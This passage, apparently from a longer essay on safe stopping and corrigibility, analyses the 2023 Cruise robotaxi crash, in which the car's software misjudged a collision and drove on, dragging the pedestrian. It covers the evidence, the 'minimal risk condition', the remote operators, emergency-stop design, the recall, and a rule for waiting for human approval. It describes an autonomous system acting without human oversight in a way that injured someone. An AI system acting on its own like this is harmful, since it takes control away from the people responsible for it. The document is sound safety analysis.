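Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator that contains two investigations Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two accounts and recommends assuming that both are as favourable to Cruise as possible. Even on that assumption, the facts about the second movement are fairly reliable, because they damaged the company.

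### From the collision to the final stop

The empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 35 km/h, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

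Exponent reconstructed what followed from the car's cameras and logs:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves again |
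| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement and the traction control reacts |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

In the second movement, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the first collision only by braking at the moment she landed in its lane, and thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical of the car, which had sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It was also tracking her and the Nissan on converging paths, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them.

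There is no such disagreement about the second movement. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What the software inferred about the collision

The car detected that it had hit something. Its software then had to either keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. Cruise explained in a recall document published by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the response depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

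To locate the impact, the software checked where it had been tracking objects just before. The woman was low on the ground in front of the car, where its laser sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, for which the response was a stop at the edge of the road (an "outermost lane stop").

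The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have completed this manoeuvre by staying where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software searched for a better place to stop. Exponent calls the misidentified side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If the software had identified the impact correctly, or the map had been accurate, the car would probably have stayed still.

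The software had also stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian about 0.3 seconds before the impact. This didn't affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. The car therefore drove off even though its software had classed the collision as one with a vulnerable road user. That makes the rule hard to defend even for a real side impact, since someone hit by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheel.

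Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so a performance level would not have reflected this danger.

The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software never recognized that someone was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise programmed its cars to continue for up to 30 metres in search of a place to pull over.

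The car took three seconds to stop after detecting the problem. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the mode the car entered only slows it gradually. The car could have stopped from 12 km/h in about 0.8 seconds if it had braked as hard as it did, on average, after hitting the pedestrian.

### The minimal risk condition

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the driverless car's version of a safe state. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines this as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts automatically when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. Koopman notes that the definition the industry uses, from the engineering body SAE, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, despite the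 name.

These definitions suit a car that can no longer drive properly. If a camera fails on a busy road, the car is usually safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane. But after a collision, the car's own movement may be the main danger, and moving away from traffic does not protect a person who is already under the wheels.

Cruise designed the pullover to take the car "away from active traffic", so stopping was not enough to complete it. When the car stopped at 1.78 seconds, the planner's next step was therefore to drive again. An industrial arm with a restart interlock would have needed a reset before it could move again, but nothing outside the planner held the car still.

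This differs from the failures in the off-switch game because the planner's objective at that moment was safety, not avoiding a stop or finishing a ride. A perfectly corrigible planner could have made the same mistake, since there was no human command to obey.

The term "minimal risk condition" also helped to obscure the movement afterwards. Cruise met the DMV the day after the collision. The engineer who presented the video recalled mentioning that the car went to a minimal risk condition, and a colleague at the meeting remembered this too. Quinn Emanuel found that this was the closest Cruise came to telling the officials that the car had moved again, and that the phrase alone would not have alerted them to the dragging. Cruise was also telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, although it stayed stopped for only a twentieth of a second before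 moving again.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise had also left the dragging out of two crash reports to NHTSA, and Fortune (2024) reports that the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### What remote staff could see and do

Nobody was supervising the car continuously. Cruise relied on contractors in Arizona, who connected to a car when something happened. They had video and sound from this car within five seconds of the impact, apparently with a slight delay. By then the car could have been moving again for about three seconds.

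Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one operator saw the woman on the bonnet and that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply, but they fit the car's logs.

An operator's rating very probably did not set the car in motion, because the car moved only 1.83 seconds after the impact. Exponent traces the decision to move to the collision software, and Cruise later told the DMV that the car had moved on its own and that remote staff gave their input after it stopped. One document does seem to give the operators a larger role. In it, Cruise staff noted before a meeting with NHTSA that remote assistance had characterised the accident as a "minor collision", so that pulling over was a permissible response.

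The operators therefore could not have prevented the movement, though a remote stop button might have shortened it. Suppose an operator connected at five seconds, needed one second to understand the video and press the button, and the car then braked for 0.8 seconds. The car would have stopped at 6.8 seconds instead of 8.8, or later if the video or the command was delayed.

A safety driver in the car would have had a much better chance of preventing the second movement. Exponent estimates that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The Cruise car moved again 4.7 seconds after the Nissan's collision, so even a slow driver could have had a foot on the brake by then. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

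The car could also have stayed still until the operators approved a movement, and five seconds would then have been soon enough for them to step in. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), lists waiting for remote confirmation among the precautions that could have avoided the dragging entirely.

But an operator can approve an unsafe movement. Cruise's response team initially classed the accident as minor based on remote assistance's description, even though the remote operators seem to have known that the car had hit someone. Koopman recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, is unambiguous. Under that rule, an operator who saw a clear road ahead would still have to locate the woman before letting the car move.

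### How emergency crews kept the car still

Emergency crews were at the scene about eight minutes after the collision. A bystander had called them, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

The crews spoke to remote assistance through the car's communication system. In a partial transcript described by Quinn Emanuel, they told the operator several times to disable the car, power it down and make sure it would not move. Koopman counts this channel among the things that went right.

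People working around the trapped woman still had to ask someone in another state to keep the car from moving. This arrangement depends on a data connection and on the operator understanding the request. An industrial-style emergency stop button on the car, which could be reset only at the button itself, would let a firefighter cut power to the wheels. The firefighter could then be sure that neither the planner nor a remote operator could restore power during the rescue.

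### The recall and the software change

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless cars. The company said the defect could cause a car to pull over after a collision when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* includes Cruise's statement that a car with the new software "would have remained stationary" in the 2 October collision. The company installed the update on its supervised test cars first.

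This statement covers one accident. A car that responds correctly to a person in front of its bumper might still misjudge a collision from another direction, or one where the person ends up under the car after the first contact.

The regulator closed its investigation on 14 January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats Cruise's statement about the update and mentions no independent test of it. By the time the investigation closed, Cruise had ceased business operations and none of its driving systems was on public roads, so further driving could not show how well the update worked.

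### What waiting for a person would cost

Cruise's cars had blocked streets and interfered with emergency crews before the accident, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over by themselves. Moving out of the way can also be safer, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or delay an ambulance. On a level crossing, staying still could be the most dangerous option.

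A rule that driverless cars may never move without human approval would therefore disrupt traffic. A car with a minor sensor fault would block its lane until an operator answered. If the mobile network failed across a district, every car stopped there would be stuck at the same time.

After a collision with a person, waiting is much easier to justify. Let q be the probability that someone is under or against the car, H the harm from driving off in that case, and W the harm from blocking the lane until an operator has looked. Waiting is better when

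q × H > W

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for 30 seconds, the car should wait whenever q is above 1 in 10,000. The ratio is invented, but q must be far higher than 1 in 10,000 just after a car has hit a pedestrian at 30 km/h. Koopman agrees that clearing the lane quickly is desirable, but thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified regardless of public pressure.

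Such waits would also be rare. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise about how its cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. A conflict with a pedestrian occurred in 1,113 of them, but a collision with one occurred in only five. Waiting after each of those five collisions would have delayed the city's traffic very little.

The number would rise if cars also waited after hitting things they could not identify, some of which would be objects such as rubbish bins. This seems worth accepting, because in San Francisco the software no longer classified the woman as a person when the car hit her. It still had enough information to keep the car still, since it had detected a collision and assumed that a vulnerable road user might be involved.

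The rule could therefore depend on what happened. After a fault without a collision, the car could pull over by itself. After hitting a person or an unidentified object, it would stay still with its hazard lights on until an operator or someone at the scene had accounted for everyone nearby. A lost connection would not count as approval to move, because it does not show that the space under the car is clear. Engineers would have to decide in advance what the car should do if nobody answers while it is stopped in a place such as a level crossing.
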